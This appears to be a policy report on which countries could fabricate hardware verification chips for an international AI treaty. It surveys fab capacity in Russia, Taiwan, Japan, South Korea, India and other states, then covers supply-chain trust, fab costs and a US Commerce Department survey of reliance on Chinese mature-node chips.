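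| Netherlands | NXP at Nijmegen | Old processes, and plans to close the fab |
| United Kingdom | None suitable for silicon logic | No domestic fab to order from |

France is probably best placed to act alone. It has 28 nm production, an FPGA designer, a supplier of special wafers and, as a nuclear-weapon state, long experience of protecting military electronics. Germany has more capacity but less control over it. The Netherlands could not make a 28 nm chip at home, though it could help build a fab almost anywhere.

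The United Kingdom fails the location test for silicon logic. Its 2023 semiconductor strategy promised up to £1 billion over ten years, mostly for research, design and specialised materials, and the government decided against building large silicon fabs. Britain could design its own verification chip, have it made at Crolles or Corbeil-Essonnes under an agreement that let British officials watch production, and inspect samples. If Britain insisted on a fab at home, the realistic choice would be a 130 or 180 nm line like IHP's, and it would have to import nearly all the machines.

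## Russia: chipmaking under sanctions

Russia has a domestically owned foundry that makes chips at 90 and 180 nm, so it could supply a small verification programme. A large order would be much harder to fill because Russian fabs run on foreign machines and depend on parts and materials that reach them despite sanctions.

The main Russian fabs are in Zelenograd, a district of Moscow that the Soviet government built for electronics. Belarus also has a fab, which makes chips at older nodes.

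| Company and site | Nodes | Wafer size | Capacity (WSPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikron, Zelenograd | 90 to 180 nm | 200 mm | About 3,000 in 2022 |
| NM-Tech, Zelenograd | 130 and 250 nm announced, 90 nm in development | 200 mm | 3,000 or 15,000 planned |
| Angstrem, Zelenograd | About 600 nm and older | 100 and 150 mm | Not published |
| Integral, Minsk | 350 nm and older | Up to 200 mm | Not published |

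Most of this information comes from the companies, and outsiders can confirm little of it.

### Mikron

Mikron is the only Russian company that clearly makes digital chips in volume at 180 nm or below. Its parent, Element Group, says in *About the company* that no other Russian company mass-produces chips at 90 nm. This claim has some outside support, because the Moscow designer MCST had Mikron make a version of its Elbrus processor at 90 nm in the 2010s. Mikron does not say how its wafers divide between 90 and 180 nm.

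The 180 nm line came from Europe. Evertiq's *Mikron buys licensce from ST to make EEPROMs* quotes a Russian trader who expected a copy of STMicroelectronics' fab at Rousset, France, running 1,500 to 2,000 wafers a month. STMicroelectronics confirmed the technology transfer but not the details. EEPROM is a type of non-volatile memory, so Mikron started with the kind of process a verification chip would need.

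Mikron now makes chips for bank cards, identity documents and transport tickets. It also sells the MIK32 Amur, a 180 nm RISC-V microcontroller with on-chip EEPROM. An inspector could probably use the Amur to store a key or compare two short results, but it is far too slow for a network tap.

In April 2022 Mikron planned to double its output to 6,000 wafers a month by 2025 with used machines, according to ICT.Moscow's *Mikron Plans to Increase Production of Silicon Wafers for Chips by 2025* (2022), which implies it was making about 3,000 at the time. There is no good public evidence that Mikron reached the target, so 3,000 wafers a month is the safer capacity figure for planning.

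The company is also short of money. It lost money in 2025 and has pledged buildings and equipment as collateral for loans of more than 11.6 billion roubles (roughly $155 million), according to CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026). Its lenders are unlikely to let a foreign company take over the fab, but the debt leaves less money for new machines.

### Angstrem and NM-Tech

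Angstrem is an old military supplier whose processes are too coarse for a compact verification chip. In February 2026 a court approved an 18-month rescue plan in Angstrem's bankruptcy proceedings, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

A separate company, Angstrem-T, was supposed to bring Zelenograd a modern fab. The German firm M+W Zander began building it in 2008. The machines were expected to be installed at the end of 2009, according to Evertiq's *M + W Zander builds semiconductor factory for ANGSTREM-T in Russia* (2008). Many of them were used tools from AMD, and they spent years in storage. The United States sanctioned the company in 2016, and it later went bankrupt. The state development bank VEB.RF then backed a successor, NM-Tech.

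NM-Tech says it has mastered 250 and 130 nm processes and will bring the fab to full capacity in 2028. *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (Dexter, 2026) gives that capacity as 15,000 wafers a month, whereas CNews cites a government planning document that gives 3,000. The lower figure may describe a first stage. VEB.RF has opened a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles (about $1.6 billion), but it must be repaid by the end of 2027, before the fab is supposed to reach full capacity.

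If NM-Tech succeeds, Russia will have a second foundry that takes outside designs. The company also plans a secure RISC-V microcontroller. But according to CNews, it has tried to conceal its projects since 2022. The word "mastered" could also mean anything from a few good wafers to steady production. A treaty planner should probably not count on NM-Tech yet.

### Integral and Planar in Belarus

Integral, in Minsk, supplies chips to Russian industry, including weapons makers. A circuit that fits in 25 mm² at 90 nm would need about fifteen times that area at Integral's 350 nm, so the company could make only very simple verification parts.

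Planar, also in Minsk, is more important. It built lithography equipment for the Soviet Union and is now developing machines with the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC). Russia would depend on a foreign supplier for these machines, but Belarus is a close ally and might join a treaty on the same side.

### What Russia lost in 2022

MCST and Baikal Electronics designed Russia's best processors for 28 and 16 nm, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, TSMC stopped taking their orders. The designers had no domestic fab to move to, because Russia had nothing newer than 90 nm. By the rough scaling used earlier, moving a design from 28 to 90 nm increases its area about tenfold.

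Mikron kept its fab, but the United States put it under full sanctions in March 2022. Western export controls also stopped it from openly buying new machines, spare parts, some gases and chemicals, and servicing from the companies that had built its equipment.

Production continued partly because restricted goods and know-how still reached Russia. Dutch journalists, using Russian customs records, have reported that parts for older ASML machines reached Russian companies through Chinese intermediaries. Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have also sent restricted electronics to Russia. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML and NXP employee to three years in prison for sharing technical files with a contact in Russia. Chinese companies could sell Russia many materials directly.

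Element lost 2.96 billion roubles in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 2 billion a year earlier, according to CNews' *Главный чиповый холдинг России получил выручку 15,78 миллиарда* (2026). The company blamed sanctions, inflation, high interest rates and a production incident that cost 1.9 billion roubles. The war has also directly affected some chip plants. In January 2025, a Ukrainian drone attack stopped work at Kremniy El in Bryansk, which makes military components.

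### Russian lithography machines

In July 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said Russia was working to localise the whole chipmaking chain, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. The next table compares the dates officials gave in 2023 with the position in late 2026.

| Goal | Date given in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography machine | 2024 | Prototype in 2024; first production model due for delivery in December 2026 |
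| 130 nm lithography machine | 2026 | Prototype announced; acceptance tests due to end by December |
| 28 nm chip production | 2027 | Planned fab would start at 55 to 40 nm and reach 28 nm five years later |
| 14 nm chip production | 2030 | Fab due for completion by 2036 |

*В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) describes the revised 28 nm plan. The 14 nm date comes from CNews, which obtained a strategy for a new state-backed chip company. Preparation for the 14 nm fab would not finish until 2029.

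Russia has come much closer to its targets for machines than to its targets for fabs. ZNTC had begun selling the 350 nm machine by April 2026, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). Dexter reports a base price of 392 million roubles (about $5.3 million) and a build time of about 18 months. The first customer, Mapper, makes tiny mechanical devices from silicon, so its experience will provide little evidence about making logic chips. The second machine is for a company in the Element group.

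A 350 nm machine could help a 180 nm fab by printing the coarser layers. ZNTC's machine can process up to 43 wafers of 200 mm an hour, so running half the time, it would complete about 188,000 exposures a year. A fab making 18,000 wafers a year with 25 exposures each would need 450,000. If half of those were coarse enough, two machines could handle them, provided they aligned the layers accurately. The fine layers would still need an imported machine.

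The 130 nm machine is meant to fill that gap. Life.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия создали первый литограф на 130 нанометров* (2026) reports that First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov announced the joint prototype with Belarus. According to РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026), industry minister Anton Alikhanov said in September that Russian lasers for the machine had passed tests and that acceptance tests of the machine would start in the autumn. The laser is an achievement if it proves reliable, since even ASML has to import its lasers from outside Europe. Russia had a specification for a 90 nm scanner but had not yet chosen a contractor.

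ZNTC plans to start delivering the 130 nm machine in 2027. In *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, Shilov (2026) considers volume production unlikely before 2029. His date seems more realistic, because the simpler 350 nm machine took more than two years to go from prototype to a first planned delivery. Chinese companies showed interest in ZNTC's equipment in October, according to the newspaper Vedomosti, but this may not lead to orders.

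ZNTC has also developed an electron-beam machine, rated at 150 nm, that can write photomasks or draw patterns directly on wafers, according to CNews. The machine is slow, but it could be useful for verification because Russia could make the masks for a 180 nm chip without any foreign party handling them, and perhaps make a few auditing-room devices without masks.

### Could Mikron make enough chips?

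At a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month, Mikron would need half its capacity for a year to meet the small-chip demand of 1,500 wafers a month. The large-chip demand of 7,500 wafers a month is two and a half times its capacity.

The node largely determines which of these cases applies to Russia. By the same rough scaling, a circuit that fits in 25 mm² at 90 nm needs 100 mm² at 180 nm, so using the older, easier process means filling the large order instead of the small one. The table uses the same order of ten million chips and the same assumptions about spares and defects as before.

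| Node | Chip area | Wafers a month for a year | The same with five times the defects | Time on a 3,000-wafer line, at the lower defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 25 mm² | 1,500 | 1,800 | 6 months |
| 130 nm | 52 mm² | 3,400 | 5,200 | 14 months |
| 180 nm | 100 mm² | 7,500 | 16,800 | 30 months |

Worn machines spoil more chips. Russia could tolerate poor yields at 90 nm, but at 180 nm they would mean taking more than five years to fill the order, although the older process should also be less sensitive to small defects.

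Russia could supply itself at 90 nm as long as imports continued and the government gave the order priority. At 180 nm it could do so only for a smaller programme or over several years, and at 130 nm it would probably need NM-Tech. A government order would also displace other work. Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager whom Dexter quotes, estimates that Russian demand at 90 nm and older is about 30,000 wafers a month and that domestic lines process about 8,000. The 8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with 3,000 at Mikron unless Mikron has expanded or Lapotko counts other lines.

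Russia has few AI data centres, so a treaty might not require it to make ten million chips. Ten thousand comparison devices would fit on about 46 wafers, even at 180 nm. But Mikron could not make enough chips if Russia had to supply one for every AI processor in the United States or China.

### Packaging could be slower than the fab

Russia has added several packaging lines since 2022. The research institute NIIET, part of Element, has one designed for up to 10 million chips a year, but it made about 1.5 million in roughly its first year. ZNTC planned a line for 100,000 chips a month (www1.ru, 2026), and Technopolis Moscow's *A new assembly and testing complex* (2026) describes another for 200,000.

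At full capacity, these three could together package 13.6 million chips a year. A doubled order of 20 million would therefore take about 18 months, three times as long as Mikron would need to make the wafers at 90 nm. Mikron's own packaging lines would help. The trade magazine *Электроника* reported in 2024 that Mikron had opened one line for plastic packages and another for bank-card and SIM modules.

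Russian press reports in 2024 said around half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective. Those processors have hundreds of connections, so packaging them takes more precision than packaging a small verification chip would.

### The four tests and the age of the machines

Russia passes the location test at 90 and 180 nm but has no fab for 28, 40 or 65 nm. It also passes the ownership test, because Mikron's parent is Russian and the state-controlled bank Sberbank bought a large stake in 2026.

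Russia fails the supply test because Mikron would eventually run out of imported wafers, resists and parts if China stopped selling and the smuggling routes closed. This dependence also makes Russia a weaker candidate for the third party in the auditing room, because American inspectors could reasonably suspect Chinese influence over its supplies.

Russia also fails the tool test, but it is trying to pass at a less advanced node than China is. NIITM, another Element company, has built etching and deposition machines, though there is little evidence that they are used in volume production. Russia has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of having a 180 nm line running entirely on Russian machines by the end of 2028. The line would need more than lithography machines, and the 130 nm prototype has not yet been shown to work in a fab.

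Russian experience does show that old chipmaking machines can last a very long time. CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026) obtained a breakdown of Element's equipment by age:

| Year of manufacture | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 43% |
| 1990 to 1999 | 15% |
| 2000 to 2009 | 7% |
| 2010 or later | 9% |
| Not stated | 27% |

CNews puts the share of machines built before 2000 at over 60%, but these figures add up to 58%. Among machines with a known build date, the share is nearly four-fifths. CNews also reports that the lack of parts and servicing directly lowers the share of chips that work. Element replies that a machine's age reflects the process it is used for rather than its condition, and that the company's newest lines are the 200 mm ones. Many of the oldest machines process 60 to 100 mm wafers, with features of a micron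 or more, and some are used only to assemble chips.

The age figures are therefore weak evidence about how long a 90 nm line would last. Mikron's survival since 2022 is better evidence, although its imports never fully stopped. Its survival suggests that a mature-node fab can run for more than four years without official support from Western toolmakers, as long as someone will sell it parts. Under a complete cutoff, Mikron could reserve its remaining parts and photoresist for verification chips and might keep a small 180 nm programme going for a year or two, but a single broken scanner could end it much sooner.

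## Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India and states without fabs

Companies in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea own enough mature-node capacity to make the chips a treaty would need many times over. India's only working fab for digital chips is less than a quarter the size of Russia's Mikron, but the government owns it and packages chips on the same site. Most other states have no fab of their own, including the Gulf states, which are building some of the world's largest AI data centres.

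The table gives capacity in 200 mm wafers a month.

| Location | Company and home of its owner | Nodes | Capacity (WSPM) | Takes outside designs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | UMC (Taiwan) | 14 nm and older | 990,000, including fabs abroad | Yes |
| Taiwan | Vanguard (Taiwan) | 110 nm and older | About 280,000, including Singapore | Yes |
| Taiwan | Powerchip (Taiwan) | 28 nm and older | Shared with memory | Yes |
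| Taiwan | TSMC's older fabs (Taiwan) | 28 nm and older | Not published by node | Yes |
| Japan | Renesas (Japan) | About 40 nm and older | Not published | Not routinely |
| Kumamoto, Japan | TSMC (Taiwan) | 12 to 28 nm, some 40 nm | 124,000 planned | Yes |
| Kuwana, Japan | UMC (Taiwan) | 40 to 90 nm | About 80,000 | Yes |
| South Korea | Samsung (South Korea) | 28 nm, and 65 to 180 nm | Not published by node | Yes |
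| South Korea | DB HiTek (South Korea) | 90 nm and older | About 150,000 | Yes |
| South Korea | SK keyfoundry (South Korea) | 110 nm and older | About 90,000 | Yes |
| Mohali, India | Semi-Conductor Laboratory (Indian government) | 180 nm | 700 | Some |
| Dholera, India | Tata (India), not yet open | 28 to 110 nm | Up to 112,500 planned | Yes |

### Taiwan

UMC is probably the best place in Taiwan to order a verification chip, because it offers embedded non-volatile memory at nodes from 350 to 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產* (黃, 2026) reports that UMC shipped the equivalent of 1.212 million 300 mm wafers in the third quarter of 2026 and used 92% of its capacity. That implies a capacity of about 440,000 such wafers a month, or the equivalent of 990,000 wafers at 200 mm. The doubled order for ten million small chips would need 0.15% of that capacity.

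Demand from AI is competing for this capacity. UMC is moving some production to advanced packaging and silicon photonics, according to *联电 2026Q3 晶圆出货创历史新高，营收同比增长 25.6%、环比增长 8.0%* (金融界, 2026). It also expects its average prices to rise by about 10% in 2027, according to *開成法會了？聯電法說後股價重挫9% 早盤失守120元* (黃, 2026). TSMC is converting 40 to 90 nm lines to packaging work for AI processors. Powerchip agreed in early 2026 to sell its newest fab to the American memory maker Micron. A government could still buy its wafers, but at a higher price each year.

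Taiwan passes the location and ownership tests at every node from 180 to 28 nm, but fails the tool test because it has no lithography supplier. It is weak on the supply test because it imports more than 95% of its energy and generates about half of its electricity from natural gas, of which it can store only a couple of weeks' supply. Under a Chinese blockade, the fabs could run out of power long before they ran out of photoresist, so Taiwan would have an unusually strong reason to make its chips early and store them.

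### Could Taiwan sign a treaty?

Only about a dozen governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and the United States and China do not. China would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a state. But negotiators could hardly ignore Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors there.

Other agreements have included Taiwan without calling it a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part in Pacific fisheries management as a "fishing entity". The closest precedent is its arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan lost its place in the agency after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, but the agency's inspectors still visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that involves the United States. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement or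 use a word such as "jurisdictions", as Cankaya's proposal does.

Under the nuclear model, Taiwan would be a Prover but not a Verifier. It would still want its own chips to make sure that inspectors' devices did not leak TSMC's secrets. It could not expect to be the third party in the auditing room, because China would object.

### Japan

Japan has many fabs, but few Japanese companies make digital chips for other firms. The OECD counts 73 companies with fabs in the country. The five largest (Kioxia, Sony, Toshiba, Micron and Renesas) hold 58% of the capacity and use most of that share for memory, image sensors and power chips.

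Renesas is the most useful of them for verification. It makes microcontrollers with embedded flash memory for cars, and buys its newest ones from TSMC. As with Texas Instruments, the government would probably do better to give Renesas a specification than a finished layout. The government and Renesas know each other well, since a state-backed fund rescued the company in 2013 and remained a shareholder for a decade. Relying on one site would be risky. A fire at Renesas's main fab in Naka in March 2021 stopped a production line for about a month, and output took around three months to recover.

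Most ordinary foundries in Japan at 65 nm or below are foreign-owned. TSMC holds a large majority of the Kumamoto fab, with Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority partners. UMC has fully owned the Kuwana fab, formerly Fujitsu's, since 2019. Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes 65 and 45 nm chips at Uozu. Japan passes the ownership test down to about 40 nm through Renesas, but it would depend on TSMC at 28 nm.

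Japan comes closest to passing the tool test, and its one known gap, in copper-plating equipment, would not matter on a 180 nm line with aluminium wiring. It is probably the only state whose own companies could equip a 180 nm line with machines already proven in mass production, though those companies would still import some components. Japan's wafer and photoresist makers would also help it last longer than most states if imports stopped, although it imports nearly all its fuel and many raw materials.

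### South Korea

Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is at nodes between 6 and 22 nm, according to the OECD, because Samsung and SK Hynix mainly make memory. The rest is more than enough to make the chips for a treaty. The small-chip order would use about 1% of DB HiTek's capacity or 1.7% of SK keyfoundry's, though both companies specialise in power and analog chips. Samsung is a better choice for a dense digital chip. It has a 28 nm foundry process and older 200 mm lines, and it already designs security chips for phones and bank cards.

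South Korea passes the location and ownership tests, and it has already coped with a limited disruption to its supplies. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking materials, including some photoresists and the hydrogen fluoride used for etching and cleaning. Korean chipmakers drew on their stocks, bought from other countries and helped local firms expand, and no major fab had to close. But Japan kept approving many shipments, so the disruption was much milder than an embargo would have been. The episode also shows that one US ally can disrupt another's supplies.

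Korean companies make good cleaning and deposition tools but no lithography scanners, so the country fails the tool test.

### India's state fab at Mohali

The Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) in Mohali, northern India, designs, fabricates, packages and tests chips at one government site. It would therefore satisfy Cankaya's rule on domestic fabrication and assembly without involving a private company. Most of its chips go to space, defence and medical users, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*.

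SCL's fab is very small. Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025) puts its capacity at 700 wafers a month, with a target of 1,500. At 180 nm, each chip would have the larger area of 100 mm², so the doubled order of ten million would take nearly 11 years at present capacity and five years after the upgrade. Ten thousand comparison devices for auditing rooms would take about two days.

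The laboratory's tender, *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Augmentation & Enhancement of Existing 8-inch Fab*, requires the contractor to supply 35 machines and upgrade 22 others within 33 months. Several of the upgrades replace floppy disk drives with USB drives. The tender lists one 248 nm Nikon scanner to upgrade and a second of the same model to buy, so the finest layers may now depend on a single machine. Nearly all the equipment comes from Japanese and American companies, so India fails the supply and tool tests.

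The government has set aside 4,500 crore rupees (about $505 million) and will keep operating the site itself, according to DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test*. *SCL Mohali to get ₹4,500-cr facelift* (Gupta, 2025) quotes the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that capacity would grow a hundredfold. That would mean 70,000 wafers a month, far more than the tender asks for or the budget could buy, so the tender's 1,500 is the figure to plan with. Under the tender's timetable, the work could have finished in mid-2028 at the earliest. In *Regarding need for financial audit and modernization of Semi Conductor Laboratory (SCL)*, the member of parliament Manish Tewari has complained of repeated delays to earlier upgrades.

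India might be a good third party for the auditing room because it isn't a treaty ally of the United States or China. China could object, citing India's machines and the two countries' border dispute, but every candidate with a fab has some similar drawback.

### Tata's fab at Dholera

India's first large commercial fab is under construction at Dholera, in Gujarat. Tata Electronics owns it, and Taiwan's Powerchip supplies the manufacturing processes. The plan is for up to 50,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across, according to Inc42's *Tata's Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India's First Chip*.

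The fab was due to start production by the end of 2026, but TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw now expects commercial operations in mid-2028. The fab will also start with older technology than expected. Tata says it always meant to begin at 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later, but Inc42 reports that Powerchip's chairman had promised 28 nm chips at the start. A 90 nm chip might be better for verification anyway, because inspectors could examine it more easily.

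Construction of the Dholera fab was at an advanced stage by 3 December 2026, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). Two Japanese companies have agreed to support the fab. Sumitomo Chemical will supply photoresists and other chemicals, and Fujifilm plans a materials plant nearby. If the fab opens as planned, India will pass the location and ownership tests at nodes from 110 nm to 55 nm, and eventually at 28 nm. It will still rely on imported machines and, probably for several years, on Powerchip's engineers.

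### Singapore and Israel

Singapore passes the location test but fails the ownership test. GlobalFoundries, UMC and Vanguard all have fabs there, and NXP and TSMC jointly own another. Singapore once had its own foundry, Chartered Semiconductor, but the state investment company Temasek sold its controlling stake to Abu Dhabi in 2009, and the fabs became part of GlobalFoundries.

Israel passes the ownership test at 130 and 180 nm because Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company with many foreign shareholders, makes chips at these nodes for outside customers at Migdal HaEmek. Intel agreed to buy Tower in 2022 but dropped the deal the following year, when Chinese regulators had still not approved it. Intel's own fab in Israel is American-owned and makes much more advanced chips. Neither Singapore nor Israel could supply a fab without imports or build the machines for one.

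### Buying chips from someone else

A state without a fab might still need verification chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building an AI campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and American companies will be among the main users. As the Prover, the Emirates would want to be sure that inspectors' devices did not leak its customers' data. Abu Dhabi controls GlobalFoundries and could ask it for chips, but the company's fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and any of those governments could stop a shipment. Abu Dhabi announced plans for a fab at home around 2010 but never built one.

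The simplest choice is to buy from an ally, which protects the buyer from the ally's rivals but not from the ally itself. From 1970, for example, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 governments, including Saudi Arabia and several NATO members. Buyers had trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral.

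A state could instead buy chips from several makers and take some apart. The buyer should choose these samples at random from the full delivery, because a dishonest maker would send clean ones. If the state buys 1,000 chips, ten of which are bad, and destroys 100 to inspect them, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one bad chip. If only one of the 1,000 is bad, the chance is 10%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it inspects, but it might miss altered dopants.

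Buying stock FPGAs through ordinary distributors, without revealing their purpose, would make the buyer harder to target. Aarne and Petrie similarly recommend that each customer for treaty devices receive a random selection, so that an attacker cannot direct a bad batch to a chosen victim.

### Can outsiders trust a device with one chip from each bloc?

Aarne and Petrie argue that an outsider could trust their two-chip device unless the rival blocs colluded, because each chip would block the use of any backdoor in the other.

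The argument is strong for false reports. If the American chip reported a forbidden training run as harmless, the Chinese chip would give a different result, and the outsider would not need to trust either government. Such a device would be quite useful to a state that only wanted to know whether the two powers were keeping their promises.

Comparing the two chips' outputs works less well for secrecy. Both chips see the outsider's data, and the comparison checks what they send but not necessarily when they send it. One chip could hide a message in small delays while its output stayed correct. The outsider would need its own equipment to remove such signals, and would again have to find a trustworthy chip for it.

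Shutdowns are a bigger problem because they require no collusion. Either bloc could make its chip give a wrong answer on command, and the mismatch would lock the outsider's AI processors. Aarne and Petrie recognise a similar danger between the blocs. They advise against letting one bloc make the only security processor for the other's AI chips, because it could use deliberate flaws to restrict those chips. An outsider with the two-chip device would face that danger from both blocs. A device that raised an alarm instead of locking would be much safer for the outsider, but weaker at enforcing rules.

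Rivals also sometimes cooperate against others. In 1977, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test site, and both put pressure on South Africa to stop. Two AI powers might similarly agree that nobody else should catch up. One bloc could also gain control of both chips by infiltrating the other's factory. If each bloc had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%.

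An outsider could get some of the same protection on better terms by designing its own chip and having two foundries make it, for example SkyWater in the United States and Hua Hong in China. It would write the specification, compare the outputs itself and decide how to respond to a mismatch. Both foundries would have to agree, and export controls might stop them. Timing signals would remain a risk, but neither bloc could lock the device without the owner's consent.

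### What a small new fab would cost

In recent projects, small fabs compare badly with large ones on cost. The figures for the two Singapore fabs come from Tom's Hardware, and the investment figure for Dholera comes from Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to start India's first chip fab with 90nm technology*.

| Project | Nodes | Added capacity (WSPM) | Cost | Cost per wafer of monthly capacity |
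|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Singapore | 28 nm and older | 84,000 | $4 billion | $47,000 |
| UMC, Singapore | 22 and 28 nm | 68,000 | $5 billion | $74,000 |
| Tata, Dholera | 28 to 110 nm | 112,500 | $10.7 billion | $95,000 |
| SCL upgrade, Mohali | 180 nm | 800 | $505 million | $630,000 |

The last figure exaggerates the difference, because the Mohali money also has to replace worn machines and modernise the site. But Mohali already has a building, a cleanroom and experienced staff, and a newcomer would have to provide all three. Filler and Reinhardt's estimate of $100 million for a new 180 nm fab therefore looks too low for such a state. A fab making 1,500 wafers a month at 130 or 180 nm would more realistically cost perhaps $400 million to $1 billion. Used machines could reduce the cost, if enough were for sale. Buying a working fab is far cheaper (SkyWater paid about $100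 million for Fab 25 in Austin), but a state without fabs has none to buy at home.

Building one would probably take four to six years. UMC, with decades of experience, allows at least 20 months for construction alone in its latest expansions, according to StatementDog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Vaishnaw has said a fab typically takes three to four years to reach production, siliconindia's *Tata's Dholera Plant to Launch India's first Semiconductor Chip by 2026* reports. The prime minister laid Dholera's foundation stone in March 2024, according to Clarke's *Tata's Indian fab to produce silicon in 2026, say reports*, so that fab will have taken more than four years if it opens in mid-2028. The Mohali tender allowed more than seven months just to choose a contractor and sign the agreement.

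### Would it be worth building?

For most states, building a fab only for a treaty would make little sense. If the fab cost $600 million and the state needed 10,000 chips, each chip would cost $60,000 before wages and materials, whereas a commercial foundry might charge about $5 per chip for the silicon. The fab would also depend on imported machines and chemicals, so the state would pass the location and ownership tests but fail the other two.

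A Gulf state could afford a fab more easily, since a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, but it would struggle to find a few hundred experienced engineers and keep them busy once the order was complete. A secure packaging plant and a laboratory that takes chips apart would cost much less, could open sooner, and would be useful whichever country made the wafers.

A small fab is easier to justify if it has other work, as Mohali does with India's space programme. Several neutral states could also share one if they trusted each other more than they trusted either rival. At 1,500 wafers a month, a shared fab could make about 330,000 of the larger 100 mm² chips each month, enough for its owners and for the third party's devices in other countries' auditing rooms.

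## The US investigations into reliance on Chinese mature-node chips

A state that buys chips instead of making them needs to know which fab they came from. Between 2024 and 2026 the US government ran several inquiries into American reliance on mature-node chips from China, mainly because it feared that subsidised Chinese fabs would drive competitors out of business. None of the inquiries concerned an AI treaty, but one, a Commerce Department survey, is the best public evidence of how hard it is to trace a chip. It found that many large companies could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

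### The Commerce Department survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent its questionnaires in January 2024 and published the results that December. It conducted the survey under the Defense Production Act, which makes responses compulsory (BIS, 2024).

BIS received answers from 97 end users, which are companies that put chips into their own products. They worked in defence and aerospace, cars, consumer goods, industrial equipment, medicine and technology, and had combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion a year. Their products contained an estimated $111 billion of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales in 2023. BIS also questioned 22 chip suppliers that it expected to use Chinese foundries.

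BIS counted a chip as Chinese-made only if a Chinese-owned foundry in China had fabricated the wafer. A chip from TSMC's Nanjing fab did not count, and neither did a Taiwanese chip packaged in China.

Among the end users, 44% could not determine whether their products contained any chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38% said some did, and 17% could rule it out. BIS also asked about individual products, weighted the answers by revenue, and made a second count that included foreign-owned fabs in China.

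| Who made the chips | Products that contained or likely contained one | Products whose makers were highly confident of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned foundries | 66% | 10% |
| Any fab in China | 84% | Less than 1% |

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from. The press release that quoted him slightly overstated the results, giving 44% as "about half" and 66% as "more than 2/3".

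### How use can be widespread and small at once

Chips from Chinese-owned foundries made up only about 2.8% of the chips in these products by number, and 1.3% by value. This is compatible with the 66% figure because a product may contain many chips and counts if even one is from a Chinese-owned foundry. If each chip independently had a 2.8% chance of coming from such a foundry, a product with *n* chips would have a 1 − 0.972^*n* chance of containing at least one.

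| Chips in the product | Chance of at least one from a Chinese-owned foundry |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 38 | 66% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,700 | Almost 100% |

The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips. At 2.8%, about 48 of them would be Chinese-made.

A company orders the same part for a whole product line, so Chinese-made chips cluster in some products and are missing from others. Products with mature-node chips often contain hundreds of them, so random buying would have put a Chinese-made chip in nearly every one. Clustering probably explains part of the gap between nearly all products and the 66% reported. Ignorance may explain some of the rest, since the makers of a further 11% of products, by revenue, knew too little to give any estimate.

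The two percentages also show that the Chinese-made chips cost, on average, less than half as much as the others. BIS attributes the lower price to Chinese foundries' focus on simple, low-cost types. Chinese-made chips accounted for about $1.4 billion of the $111 billion. Mature-node chips are cheap everywhere. They made up 88% of world chip sales by volume in 2023 but 40% by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

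Three large companies accounted for more than half of the mature-node chips that respondents identified, and for 80% of those from Chinese-owned foundries. If the three used exactly half of all the chips, about 4.5% of theirs came from Chinese-owned foundries, compared with 1.1% for the other 94 companies. A sample without them would have produced a much lower figure for Chinese-owned foundries' share. The three also knew more than average about their suppliers, so the low share among the rest could reflect poor records as well as lower use.

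BIS is somewhat reassured that estimates varied little with companies' knowledge. By value, the Chinese-made share was 1.6% among respondents fully confident in their answers, 0.7% among those with fairly high confidence and 1.1% among the less confident. This similarity is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because companies with little information may have guessed.

### Why American suppliers use Chinese foundries

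The chip suppliers had better information than their customers, and their answers also point to a small Chinese share. Companies that did not use Chinese-owned foundries made three-quarters of the chips sold by US firms. The others used Chinese foundries for 6% of their production, which works out to 1.5% of the total.

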